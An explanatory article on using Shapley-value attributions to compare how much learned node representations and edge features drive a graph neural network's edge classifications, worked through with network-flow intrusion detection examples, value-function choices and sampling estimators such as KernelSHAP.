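# Using Shapley values to compare how much node representations and edge features drive a graph model's predictions

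## What are node representations and edge features, and why compare them?

A graph is a set of things (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). Graph models are machine-learning models, usually graph neural networks, that make predictions from graphs. A model that classifies connections commonly uses two kinds of input: a vector it has learned for each of the two connected nodes, called a node representation, and a list of measurements of the connection itself, called its edge features. Researchers compare the two to find out how much each contributed to the prediction. One way to do this uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. Researchers compute a share for every input number, group the shares by type of input, and compare the average size of a share in each group.

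### A computer network as a graph

When two machines exchange data, the routers between them can log a short summary of the exchange, called a flow record. *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2020) describes a flow as a sequence of packets between two endpoints, all with the same addresses, ports and protocol. The record leaves out the content of the packets. Sarhan and colleagues converted four public collections of network traffic into a common record format, NetFlow, and kept 12 fields per flow. Four of these are the address and port number of each endpoint. The other eight are the bytes and packets sent in each direction, the duration, and three codes for the protocols and control flags.

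*Self-Supervised Learning of Graph Representations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) turns this into a graph by making each address a node and each flow an edge from the sending address to the receiving one. *E-GraphSAGE* (Lo, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) instead makes each address-port pair a node, so one machine can appear as many nodes.

Every flow in these collections has a label, either benign or the name of an attack. NF-ToN-IoT, converted from the largest of the four original collections, holds 1,379,274 flows. Of these, 80.4 per cent are attacks, including injection of malicious code, flooding from many machines at once, and password guessing. The model has to predict the label of a flow whose label it has not seen.

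The eight descriptive fields are a flow's edge features. For the flow between node i and node j, this list of numbers is usually written S_ij. Node features describe a node on its own. In a protein network that Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) use as a test case in *Advancing Edge Classification through High-Dimensional Causal Modeling of Node-Edge Interplay*, the node features come from each protein's sequence. Flow records contain nothing comparable for an address, and Lo and colleagues give every node the same starting vector, a row of ones. Their model can therefore learn about an address only from the traffic around it.

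### How a model learns a vector for a node

The technique for drawing on a node's surroundings is message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, introduced it as a common framework after noticing that at least eight existing models for graph data were variations on one scheme. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, a survey of the field, states the scheme in three lines. Writing h_i for the current vector of node i, and k for any of its neighbours, one round consists of:

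- message from k to i = MSG(h_k, h_i, S_ik)
- m_i = AGGREGATE(all messages to i)
- new h_i = UPDATE(h_i, m_i)

A "message" here is a vector that the program computes from a neighbour. AGGREGATE must give the same result regardless of the order of the neighbours, so it is usually a sum, a mean or a maximum. All nodes use the same three functions, so one trained model can run on graphs of any size.

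Take one round with invented numbers. Suppose that, unlike in the flow records, two facts are on file for each address: its count of open ports and its count of past alerts. Address i has one open port and no alerts, so h_i = (1, 0). It has exchanged traffic with three other addresses, whose vectors are (2, 1), (4, 1) and (0, 4). Let the message be the neighbour's vector unchanged and let AGGREGATE be the mean. Then

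m_i = ((2 + 4 + 0)/3, (1 + 1 + 4)/3) = (2, 2).

For UPDATE, this example uses the rule from GraphSAGE, the widely used graph network that Lo and colleagues built on. The rule joins the node's own vector and the aggregated one end to end, giving (1, 0, 2, 2), multiplies the result by a table of weights, and sets any negative number to zero. If the table's rows are (1, 0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 1, −1, 0.5), the first row gives 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the second gives 0 + 0 − 2 + 1 = −1, which becomes 0. The new vector of address i is (2, 0).

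In a real model, training adjusts the weights until the final predictions match the known labels as well as possible. A second round repeats the calculation on the new vectors. Each neighbour's vector now includes information from its own neighbours, so node i receives information from up to two steps away. After L rounds, it has received information from up to L steps away. Lo and colleagues use two rounds. Node i's vector after the last round is its node representation, z_i.

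The individual entries of z_i don't correspond to anything an analyst could look up. The first entry of h_i starts as a count of open ports, but after a single round it is a blend of that count with the neighbours' counts, and the vector contains 128 or 256 such blends. The edge features, such as duration and bytes, keep their meaning throughout. This is one reason to report node representations as a single category, because a reader would learn almost nothing from a share for the 137th entry of z_i.

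Building a vector from the surrounding traffic is worthwhile because many attacks are not visible in any single flow. In *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) review detectors that treat each flow as an independent sample, and argue that these discard the structure that reveals coordinated attacks. For example, a single connection to one port is unremarkable, but an address that tries hundreds of machines in turn is probably scanning for a way in, and the vector can reflect that pattern.

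### From the vectors to a label

The last part of the model, the prediction head, turns z_i, z_j and S_ij into a prediction. Feng and colleagues write it as a function g(z_i, z_j, S_ij) that returns a probability for each class. The simplest design joins the three vectors into one and feeds it to a small neural network. *Integrating Prior Observations for Incremental 3D Scene Graph Prediction* (2025) uses this design in a different field, where the nodes are objects in a scanned room and the model predicts the relation between two of them.

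To continue the example, let z_i = (2, 0) and z_j = (1, 1), and let S_ij = (1, 2, 1) represent duration, bytes and packets on a common scale. A simple head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. With weights (0.5, 0.2) for z_i, (−0.3, 0.4) for z_j and (0.1, 0.6, −0.2) for S_ij, the three parts contribute 1.0, 0.1 and 1.1. The standard logistic function converts their total, 2.2, into a probability of 0.90 that the flow is an attack.

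In this example, we can almost read each contribution directly from the sum. Relative to an input of all zeros, the two nodes contribute 1.1 and the flow contributes 1.1. But heads used in practice pass the inputs through several nonlinear layers or multiply node numbers by edge numbers, so a large byte count may matter only when the sender's vector has certain values. The output then has no separate node and edge terms, and we need a rule for dividing what the inputs produced jointly. Heads used in practice also take more inputs. Feng and colleagues report 256 numbers in each node representation and 8 edge features for their computer network, so the head receives 2 × 256 + 8 = 520 numbers for a single flow.

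Some models combine the two sources before this point. If a model includes edge features in the message function above, its node representations already contain some edge information. E-GraphSAGE, for example, includes the flow statistics in the messages and then classifies the flow from the two node vectors alone.

The task is called edge classification. *Edge Classification on Graphs* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines it over a graph with a table of node features, a table of edge features and a set of observed edges, some of which have known class labels. From these, the model learns to assign each remaining edge to one of C classes. Edge classification is easy to confuse with link prediction, the better-studied task of estimating whether an edge exists between two nodes, and introductions often treat the two together. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling,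 Reif and colleagues, 2021), for instance, describes edge-level tasks as predicting the "property or presence" of edges. The difference matters for comparing nodes and edges because in edge classification the flow has already happened, and its duration and byte count have been measured. In link prediction, the two addresses may never have exchanged anything, so there are usually no edge features to compare.

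### Why anyone wants the comparison

A model can score well by learning quirks of its dataset instead of what attacks look like. In many intrusion datasets, Lo and colleagues noted, only a few addresses launch the attacks, so the source address could serve as an accidental label. They replaced the source addresses with random ones before building their graph, and *Enhanced Feature Extraction for IoT Network Intrusion Detection Using GNNs and KAN* (2026) does the same. El Mahdaouy and colleagues list other defects in widely used benchmarks, including labelling errors and benign and malicious traffic recorded at artificially separate times. These defects make a high test score weak evidence that a model has learned to recognise attacks, so people also want to know what it relies on. If it relies almost entirely on node representations, it may have merely learned which machines the attackers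 used. But a model that had correctly learned to spot scanning would also rely on the nodes, so the comparison only helps an investigator decide what to check.

A model's predictions can also depend very little on the graph. *Should Graph Neural Networks Use Features, Edges, Or Both?* (Faber, Lu and Wattenhofer, 2021) tested whether popular benchmarks need a graph model at all. The paper uses "edges" to mean the pattern of connections, not their measured properties, so its question is related but different. Its results still give reason to suspect that the graph sometimes adds little. On a network of computer-science authors, a model given only the node features reliably solved 92.4 per cent of the cases, compared with 93.3 per cent for the best graph network. A case counted as reliably solved if the model got it right significantly more often than guessing would over 100 training runs.

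Another reason to compare them is to reduce the computing resources a detector needs. Sarhan and colleagues point out that a busy live network may be unable to extract or store large feature sets, and the four traffic datasets they converted originally had between 42 and 75 features each. Using a graph also takes memory and training time, and Bahi treats it as an open question when graph structure is worth those resources. If a team found that its detector made little use of either the node representations or the edge features, it would have a reason to train a lighter version without them and see whether accuracy held up.

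Sometimes the aim of the comparison is to see how a change in training affected the model. Two versions of a model may be similarly accurate but rely on their inputs quite differently, which accuracy alone would not reveal. Feng and colleagues compared the contributions of node representations and edge features before and after adding a training objective meant to make the node representations less predictive of the edge features.

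### The procedure in five steps

The comparison uses attributions. An attribution is the share of one prediction assigned to one input number, and it is positive if that number raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Using attributions to compare node representations with edge features takes five steps, each involving a choice that can change the result.

1. Choose the predictions to explain. Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 edges uniformly at random from the test set. A uniform sample reproduces whatever mix of classes the data have. By the counts Sarhan and colleagues give for NF-ToN-IoT, 1,000 flows drawn this way would include about 340 injection attacks and, on average, a single man-in-the-middle attack (one in which the attacker sits between two machines and intercepts their traffic). If the model recognises injections mainly by their edge features, the result will lean towards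 edge features, whatever it does with the rarer attacks.

2. Compute an attribution for every input number, 520 of them per flow in the network example. Before starting, the analyst has to say which output the shares should add up to (the probability of one class, say, or the raw score behind it) and what values will stand in for an input when the method treats it as absent.

3. Drop the signs. A byte count that raises the attack probability by 0.2 for one flow and lowers it by 0.2 for another has mattered both times, yet its signed average is zero. The choice is when to do this. Adding up a category's attributions first and dropping the sign of the total afterwards lets opposite contributions within the category cancel, and generally gives a smaller figure than dropping every sign at the start.

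4. Average by category. There are 512 node numbers and 8 edge numbers, so the average per number and the total per category can rank the two sources in opposite orders.

5. Compare the two figures. Within one model that means asking which category is larger and by what factor. Between two versions of a model it means asking how each figure moved, which is safe only if the outputs of both versions are on the same scale. Either way the analyst needs some idea of how far the figures would shift with a fresh sample of edges or a fresh training run, because a gap smaller than that is no finding.

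## How does the Shapley value divide one prediction among its inputs?

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley measured what playing a game is worth to each player, when players can form groups and each group can secure a known total. His paper, reprinted as *A value for n-person games* (2009), derives this value from three axioms, which are properties that any acceptable answer must have. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes the problem as dividing a surplus among the players in a fair and unique way.

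*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives the example of a landlord who owns a cornfield and two peasants who own no land. The landlord does no farm work, and the crop is worth 6 with one peasant working and 9 with both. Shapley imagines the three people arriving in a random order and credits each with the average amount their arrival adds. The landlord adds 0 by arriving first, 6 by arriving second and 9 by arriving third, which averages to 5. The two peasants are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 4 equally.

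### The formula

To apply this to a model, let each input number be a player. Write N for the set of all players and n for how many there are, which is 520 in the computer network example. A coalition S is a set of players that count as present, and the value function v(S) gives the model's output when only those players are present. The attribution of player i, written φ_i, is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

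The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i, from the empty coalition ∅ to the one containing every other player. |S| is the number of players in S, S ∪ {i} is S with i added, and ! means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1). The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S, or how much the output changes when i joins. The first bracket is the weight on that contribution. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of two.

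These weights come from counting orders of arrival, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show in a survey of attribution methods. For exactly the members of S to come before i, they must arrive first, in any of |S|! orders, then i, and then the others in any of (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Dividing the product by n!, the number of possible orders, gives the probability that i finds exactly S already there. So the formula is equivalent to a simpler instruction, the one behind the landlord's 5:

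φ_i = the average, over all n! orders, of [ v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i) ]

### Four properties that fix the answer

Textbooks now usually list four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), the output with everything present minus the output with everything absent. Game theorists normally set v(∅) to zero, but a model generally has some output even then.
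- Symmetry: two players that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same attribution.
- Null player: a player that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each player's attribution is the sum of its attributions under those two.

Shapley's original list had three axioms because one of them, the carrier axiom, covered both the efficiency and null player properties (Narahari, 2012, *The Shapley Value*).

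Serrano's example of a parliament with 100 seats, where 51 votes pass a law, illustrates the symmetry and null player properties. Two parties have 46 seats each, one has 5, and three have a single seat each. Any two of the three biggest parties make a majority, so each of the three gets a third of the power, including the party with only 5 seats. The single-seat parties never turn a losing group into a winning one, so they get nothing. Similarly, a model input with a large value can get a small attribution if the output hardly depends on it.

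The uniqueness theorem states that Shapley's formula is the only rule with all four properties for every possible value function. Additivity is the hardest of the four to justify as a matter of fairness, and Serrano regards it as a mathematical convenience. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young showed that the theorem doesn't depend on it. He replaced additivity and the null player axiom with the requirement that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games receive the same amount in both. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement gives the same formula.

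### A model with three inputs

Take a prediction head with two node numbers, a and b, and one edge feature, s. Its output is f = a + 2bs. The flow to explain has a = b = s = 1, so the output is 3. Let an absent input take the value 0, which makes v(∅) = 0. There are six orders of arrival:

| Order | a adds | b adds | s adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, s | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| a, s, b | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b, a, s | 1 | 0 | 2 |
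| b, s, a | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| s, a, b | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| s, b, a | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each input gets 1, and the total is 3, as the efficiency property requires. Neither b nor s contributes anything without the other, because their product is zero when either is zero. Whichever of the two is added later gets credit for the full 2, and each is added later in half the orders, so each averages 1.

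The same example shows why the axioms allow only one answer. Split v into two parts, one worth 1 whenever a is present and one worth 2 whenever b and s are both present. In the first part, b and s are null players, so a gets the whole 1 by efficiency. In the second, a is a null player, so b and s split the 2 equally by symmetry and efficiency. By additivity, the totals are 1 each for a, b and s. The general proof that Sarpong and Commey sketch works the same way, since any value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of parts that are each nonzero only when all the players in a particular set are present.

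Adding up by category gives the nodes 2 and the edge 1, although adding single attributions is only one way to score a category.

### What the model does without an input

We can observe that the landlord's field produces nothing when nobody works it, but we can't observe a trained model's output with inputs missing, because a head built for 520 numbers cannot run on 300 of them. The analyst therefore has to decide what the output "without" an input means. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, describes an older approach from regression analysis that trains a separate model on every subset of the inputs. Most later methods keep the one trained model and substitute values for the missing inputs. Three versions of v(S) are in common use. In each, x is the input to explain.

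The baseline version uses one reference input x′. Members of S keep their values from x, and every other input takes its value from x′:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′ for the rest)

The table above used this version with a baseline of (0, 0, 0). Common baselines are a row of zeros and the average input.

The marginal version, which many researchers call interventional, draws x′ at random from background data, such as a sample of training flows, and averages the results:

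v(S) = average over x′ of f(x_S, x′ for the rest)

The interventional value function is the average of the baseline value functions for each background point, as *QuadraSHAP* (2026) points out, so its attributions are the averages of the baseline attributions.

The conditional version averages the model's output over realistic inputs that agree with x on the members of S:

v(S) = average of f(X), given that X_S = x_S

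Unlike the marginal version, the conditional version chooses substitutes for the absent inputs based on the values of the present ones. Suppose a flow's byte count is present and its packet count is absent. The marginal version may pair a tiny byte count with a thousand packets, whereas the conditional version uses only packet counts that occur alongside that byte count. If the inputs are independent, the two versions give the same attributions.

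Even within the baseline version, the reference can decide which category comes out ahead. Suppose the analyst in the three-input example chooses (0, 1, 0) as the baseline instead. The flow's b already equals the reference, so b's arrival changes nothing, and s collects the whole 2. Background data made up of both references would average the two results:

| Reference | a | b | s | Node total | Edge total |
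|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both, averaged | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The model and the prediction are the same in all three rows, but the nodes get more credit in the first, the edge gets more in the second, and they tie in the third. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with the product of two inputs and a related attribution method, and conclude that each answer is valid relative to its baseline.

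The name "SHAP values" does not tell a reader which version a study used. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional version. To simplify the computation, they first assume that the inputs are independent, which gives the marginal version, and then optionally that the model is linear, which gives a single baseline at the average input. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, call the marginal version standard. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), which reviews the options, finds no version more broadly applicable than the others.

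### How far the uniqueness theorem reaches

The uniqueness theorem that researchers often cite to justify Shapley attributions takes v as given, but the analyst chooses v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this choice makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a defence of any particular method. They also show that an axiom can hold for v and fail for the model. In one of their examples, the output is y² and does not depend on a second input, x. The conditional version still gives x half the credit because, in the data, the value of x determines the value of y. The null player axiom holds for v, since knowing x changes the expected output, but most people would expect an input the model does not use to get zero credit.

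The baseline version gives such an input zero, and Sundararajan and Najmi prove a separate uniqueness theorem for it, with the axioms stated as properties of the model. The theorem also requires that changing an input's units does not change its attribution, and that if the output never falls as an input rises, raising that input does not lower its attribution. This is a stronger justification than the original theorem, but the analyst still has to choose the baseline.

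The best-known version of the theorem for models also contained an error. Lundberg and Lee stated that three conditions were enough to single out Shapley's formula: the attributions add up to the output, missing inputs get zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much to every coalition. They considered symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi's counterexample is a product of three inputs, each equal to 1 in the case to explain and almost always 0 in the data. Shapley's formula gives each input about a third. Crediting the inputs in one fixed order also meets the three conditions, but gives almost everything to the last input. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves the theorem with a symmetry condition restored and the formula unchanged.

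### An absent byte count and an absent embedding

An analyst can usually judge whether a substitute value for an edge feature makes sense. No flow has zero bytes, so a raw zero is a poor baseline for a byte count. If the analyst has rescaled the feature so that its average is zero, then zero represents an average amount of traffic. Substituting values can also create impossible combinations, such as 40 bytes spread over 1,000 packets, but these are easy to recognise.

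Node representations, or embeddings, are much harder to choose substitutes for, because their individual entries have no meaning. A vector of zeros may not match any address, and the average vector may not either. If half the addresses have the representation (4, 0) and the other half (0, 4), the average is (2, 2), which no address has. When every entry is a separate player, most coalitions also mix real entries with substitute ones. The head might receive 100 entries from the real sender and 156 from another address, a combination that message passing may never produce. The head will still return a probability, but training did not ensure that its output for such a vector would be sensible.

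Swapping in another address's whole vector avoids the problem. The output is then what the model would predict if a different machine had sent the same flow, but the whole vector has to be treated as one player.

The most direct way to compute the conditional version, which Sundararajan and Najmi set out, keeps only the training rows that match x exactly on every member of S. All flows from one address share the same z_i, and two addresses will rarely have exactly the same value in any nonzero entry. If no two do, fixing a single entry of z_i selects only the flows from that sender, and fixing the other 255 adds nothing. The 256 entries are then interchangeable, so symmetry gives them all the same attribution, including any that the head multiplies by zero. Accepting approximate matches helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions changed with how close a match they required.

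A model could also store the same representation as different numbers, which can change the Shapley values without changing any prediction. Suppose the three-input model stored p = a + b in place of a. Its head could compute f = p − b + 2bs, which always equals the original output. With p = 2, b = 1, s = 1 and a baseline of zeros, p gets 2, b gets 0 and s gets 1. In the original model, a and b got 1 each.

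The node total stays at 2 here, but re-encoding a group's inputs can change its total. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) uses a credit-scoring model whose inputs are the number of payments less than three months late, the number more than three months late, and income. For a borrower with 0 short delays, 40 long ones and an income of 20, the two payment counts have a combined attribution of about 1/2. If the lender records the total number of late payments instead of the short delays, and adjusts the model to give identical predictions, the combined attribution for the same payment history becomes 2/3. Chen and colleagues prove that re-encoding a group in this way cannot change the result if the whole group is one player.

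### Probability, logit or loss

An analyst must also choose which output to divide. A classifier typically computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey use the logit by default in their survey, but many analysts explain the probability instead.

Suppose the output of the three-input model is a logit, and the logistic function converts it into the probability that a flow is an attack. The logit of 3 becomes a probability of 0.953, and the baseline's logit of 0 becomes 0.5. Running the formula on the probabilities gives:

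| Output | a | b | s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Probability | 0.178 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.453 |

The inputs have equal Shapley values on the logit, but a's value is about 30 per cent larger than the others on the probability. The logistic curve flattens at high scores, so the same rise in the logit adds less probability the later it comes in the order in which inputs are added. b and s add their 2 to the logit only once both are present, so that rise tends to come later than the 1 from a.

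Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied models with two independent inputs, explaining each prediction as log-odds (the logit), as a probability and as a yes-or-no decision. The three explanations could disagree about which input mattered most, and even about whether an input pushed the output up or down. For example, when both inputs are exactly average and the model leans towards "yes", both attributions are zero for the log-odds but positive for the probability. Averaging over the possible values of an absent input pulls the expected probability towards one half. Fixing the input at its average reduces this effect, so the expected probability rises even though the expected log-odds stay the same.

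Logits have another drawback when there are more than two classes, because probabilities depend only on the differences between the classes' logits. An input that adds 5 to every class's logit gets an attribution of 5 for whichever class the analyst explains, even though it doesn't change any of the probabilities.

Another option is to explain the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction that training tries to reduce. This needs the true label. If the value function is minus the loss, a positive attribution means the input improved the prediction. If the flow in the example is actually benign, the model's 0.953 for "attack" raises the usual logarithmic loss from 0.69 at the baseline to 3.05. The three attributions then add up to −2.36, although all three are positive when explaining the probability of an attack. SAGE, a method that Sarpong and Commey describe, averages a value function of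 this kind over a whole dataset to measure how much each input contributes to accuracy. This differs from how much each input moves the output, and a model can rely heavily on an input that makes its predictions worse.

### Why a probability attribution cannot exceed 1

If the analyst explains the probability of one class, every attribution φ_i must lie between −1 and 1, which provides a check on published figures. In all three versions, v(S) is then a probability or an average of probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1, and the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) lies between −1 and 1. The weights in the formula are the probabilities that input i finds each possible coalition on arrival, so they are never negative and add up to 1. This makes φ_i a weighted average of the differences, which keeps it in the same range.

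When exact Shapley values divide one class's probability among the inputs, the average absolute attribution of a single input over many predictions cannot exceed 1. If a study reports a larger average, that average may come from logits or losses, from adding the absolute attributions of several inputs, or from errors in estimating the values.

Logit attributions have no such limit. Multiplying every logit in the example by ten turns attributions of 1, 1 and 1 into 10, 10 and 10, while the predicted class stays the same and its probability rises only from 0.953 to almost exactly 1. So if retraining merely makes a model more confident, the logit attributions of node representations and edge features can both grow, even though the model's relative reliance on the two hasn't changed.

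## Why is exact computation out of reach, and what does sampling replace?

The computation needed for an exact Shapley comparison grows in proportion to the number of predictions, so explaining 1,000 flows takes ten times as long as explaining 100. It also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, or players, because each extra player can join or stay out of every existing coalition, which doubles the number of coalitions. Explaining 1,000 flows instead of a million cuts the total work to a thousandth but doesn't reduce the work for each flow.

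In Feng and colleagues' computer network, the prediction head has 520 inputs. If each input is a player, there are 2^520 coalitions, or about 3.4 × 10^156. The table shows how many times the head would have to run to cover every coalition for 1,000 flows if 100 background rows supply the values of absent inputs.

| Players | Coalitions | Runs of the head |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 800,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.0 × 10^11 |
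| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 520 | 3.4 × 10^156 | 3.4 × 10^161 |

At a billion runs per second, the last row would take about 10^145 years. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) puts the practical limit at one or two dozen inputs. Exact computation becomes feasible if the node representations are treated as one player and the edge features as another, since two players form only four coalitions.

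### Which models allow a shortcut

Some models allow exact Shapley values to be computed without listing every coalition. In a linear model, an input's marginal contribution is the same whichever coalition it joins. Its Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average in the background data, so 520 inputs need only 520 multiplications. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists decision trees, linear models and graph neural networks among the models with known exact methods, and notes that these methods generally depend on some structure in the model.

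There is good evidence that no fast exact method exists for neural networks in general. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing exact Shapley values for a logistic regression's predicted probability is #P-hard, even if the inputs are independent. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, and every known method for that becomes impractically slow as the puzzle grows. The result extends to networks of sigmoid neurons because each neuron is a logistic regression.

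The logit of the same logistic regression is linear, so its Shapley values can be computed with one line of arithmetic. The choice of output can therefore decide whether exact computation is feasible. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, found a similar contrast for collections of decision trees. Exact values are tractable when the trees' scores are added, but intractable when the trees vote and the output is the winning class.

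Marzouk and colleagues also showed that Shapley values remain hard to compute for sigmoid networks even with a single baseline, the simplest of the value functions. Their proof relies on voting problems like Serrano's parliament, where the single-seat parties never affect the outcome. When there are many parties and very large seat numbers, no known method can quickly determine in every case whether a given party ever affects the outcome. For any such parliament, they construct a sigmoid network that imitates it, in which a party's Shapley value exceeds a certain threshold exactly when that party can affect the outcome. A fast way to compute the Shapley value would therefore also answer the voting question quickly, which is impossible unless P equals NP, and most computer scientists doubt that it does.

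These are worst-case results, so they do not show that exact computation is intractable for any particular trained head. They also do not establish how accurate an estimate can be.

### Permutation sampling

A Shapley value is an average over all orders of arrival, and we can estimate an average from a random sample. For one flow, permutation sampling works as follows:

1. Draw a random order of the 520 players and a random row x′ from the background data.
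2. Run the head on x′ and record the output.
3. Replace the numbers in x′ one at a time with the flow's own values, in the chosen order, and run the head after each replacement.
4. Credit each player with the change in the output when its value went in.
5. Repeat with new orders and rows, and average each player's credits.

The estimates are right on average. The credits from each pass also add up exactly to the difference between the flow's output and the output for x′, since each pass starts at one and ends at the other.

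Individual estimates can still be badly off. In the earlier example, f = a + 2bs, the Shapley values of a, b and s are all 1. In half of the orders, b arrives before s, and s is credited with the full 2. If only two orders are sampled at random, there is a one in four chance that both are of this type, which gives estimates of 1, 0 and 2 for a, b and s. The edge feature s then appears to have two-thirds of the credit instead of one-third. The credit for b in each order is either 0 or 2, with a standard deviation of 1, so averaging over 100 orders gives a standard error of 0.1. Halving that error would take four times as many orders.

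The analyst can easily improve the estimate by also running each order backwards. Then b comes first in one pass and s in the other, so each gets exactly 1. This cancels the sampling error whenever the inputs interact only in pairs.

One pass through 520 players needs 521 runs of the head, including the starting point. With 100 orders, each combined with all 100 background rows, one flow takes about 5.2 million runs and 1,000 flows take about 5.2 billion. If the head can process a million inputs per second, this takes nearly an hour and a half. Pairing each order with one random background row instead cuts the total to about 52 million runs, which take under a minute. The estimates remain right on average but become noisier.

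In a student dissertation, *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values*, Hieu (2023) applied a version of permutation sampling to a graph model that flags fraudulent payments. To score one feature of a transaction, the program draws a random order of the features and a random node from the surrounding part of the graph. It then builds two artificial nodes that differ only in that feature and records the difference between the model's predictions for them. This takes two model runs per contribution, while a full pass through the order takes about one. The extra runs hardly matter for Hieu's transactions, which have three features each, but with 520 features this method would roughly double the number of runs.

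In permutation sampling, the standard error of one input's estimate is the standard deviation of its credits divided by the square root of the number of sampled orders, however many other inputs there are. Jullum and colleagues argue that the number of sampled coalitions has to grow exponentially with the number of inputs to keep the accuracy acceptable, which is too pessimistic for this method.

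Most attributions are likely to be small with 520 inputs, and this is the main difficulty. When the output is a probability, the signed attributions add up to at most 1, so they average at most 0.002. Suppose an input's credit has a standard deviation of 0.1 across orders. Sampling 100 orders then gives a standard error of 0.01, five times the 0.002 average. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of that average would take around 250,000 orders.

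### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates all the attributions at once by regression. It gives each player a single number and looks for the numbers whose sums best match the values of the coalitions. If φ_b is 1 and φ_s is 1, for example, the coalition {b, s} should be worth 2 more than the empty one. The errors count with the weight

weight of S = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

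where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula breaks down for the empty and full coalitions, because it divides by zero. Implementations therefore match those two exactly, which forces the attributions to add up to v(N) − v(∅).

With three players, the other six coalitions all have a weight of 1/3. In the example, their values are:

| Coalition | Actual value | Sum when a = b = s = 1 |
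|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 1 |
| {b} | 0 | 1 |
| {s} | 0 | 1 |
| {a, b} | 1 | 2 |
| {a, s} | 1 | 2 |
| {b, s} | 2 | 2 |

No other set of numbers that adds up to 3 has a smaller total squared error, so the regression returns the exact Shapley values, even though the sums are off by 1 for four of the six coalitions. As Sarpong and Commey note, Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression over all coalitions always gives the Shapley values.

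Running the regression over all coalitions is impossible with 520 players, so KernelSHAP samples them. One common form draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights and then fits an ordinary regression. These weights favour very small and very large coalitions, so about 15 per cent of the draws have exactly one player present or exactly one absent. The analyst needs at least 519 different coalitions for the regression to have a unique answer, because there are 520 unknowns and their sum is fixed.

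Attributions can fit the sampled coalitions well and still be inaccurate. If the sample in the example is {a}, {b} and {a, b}, the attributions 1, 0 and 2 match all three values, but they are the same wrong answer that two unlucky orders gave.

KernelSHAP is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true values as the sample approaches the full set of coalitions. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes that practical samples are often many orders of magnitude smaller than the full set, although consistency still appears to help performance. Consistency is also a weak assurance for any single run, and Marzouk and colleagues describe KernelSHAP's explanations as lacking formal guarantees. However, *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025), a study of how to divide responsibility for carbon emissions, reports that KernelSHAP converges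 better than traditional Monte Carlo sampling as the number of coalitions increases.

The usual output is a list of attributions with no error bars. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) changes the sampling so that no coalition is sampled twice. This gives about the same accuracy as the established R package shapr, but it also lets users estimate the variance of each Shapley value with standard survey statistics.

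### Newer estimators and gradient shortcuts

Several recent methods, like KernelSHAP, fit a simpler function to the sampled coalitions and then take that function's Shapley values. LeverageSHAP (2025) chooses the coalitions using a measure from regression theory of how much each observation can influence the fit. PolySHAP (2026) adds terms for combinations of inputs, so it can represent a product such as 2bs directly. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* reports that adding these terms improves accuracy, but that the computation needed for the regression grows with the square of the number of terms. For 520 inputs there are 134,940 possible pairs, so fitting all of them would require a very large regression. *ShapleyOG*, an adaptive estimator based on Gaussian processes, appeared in November 2026.

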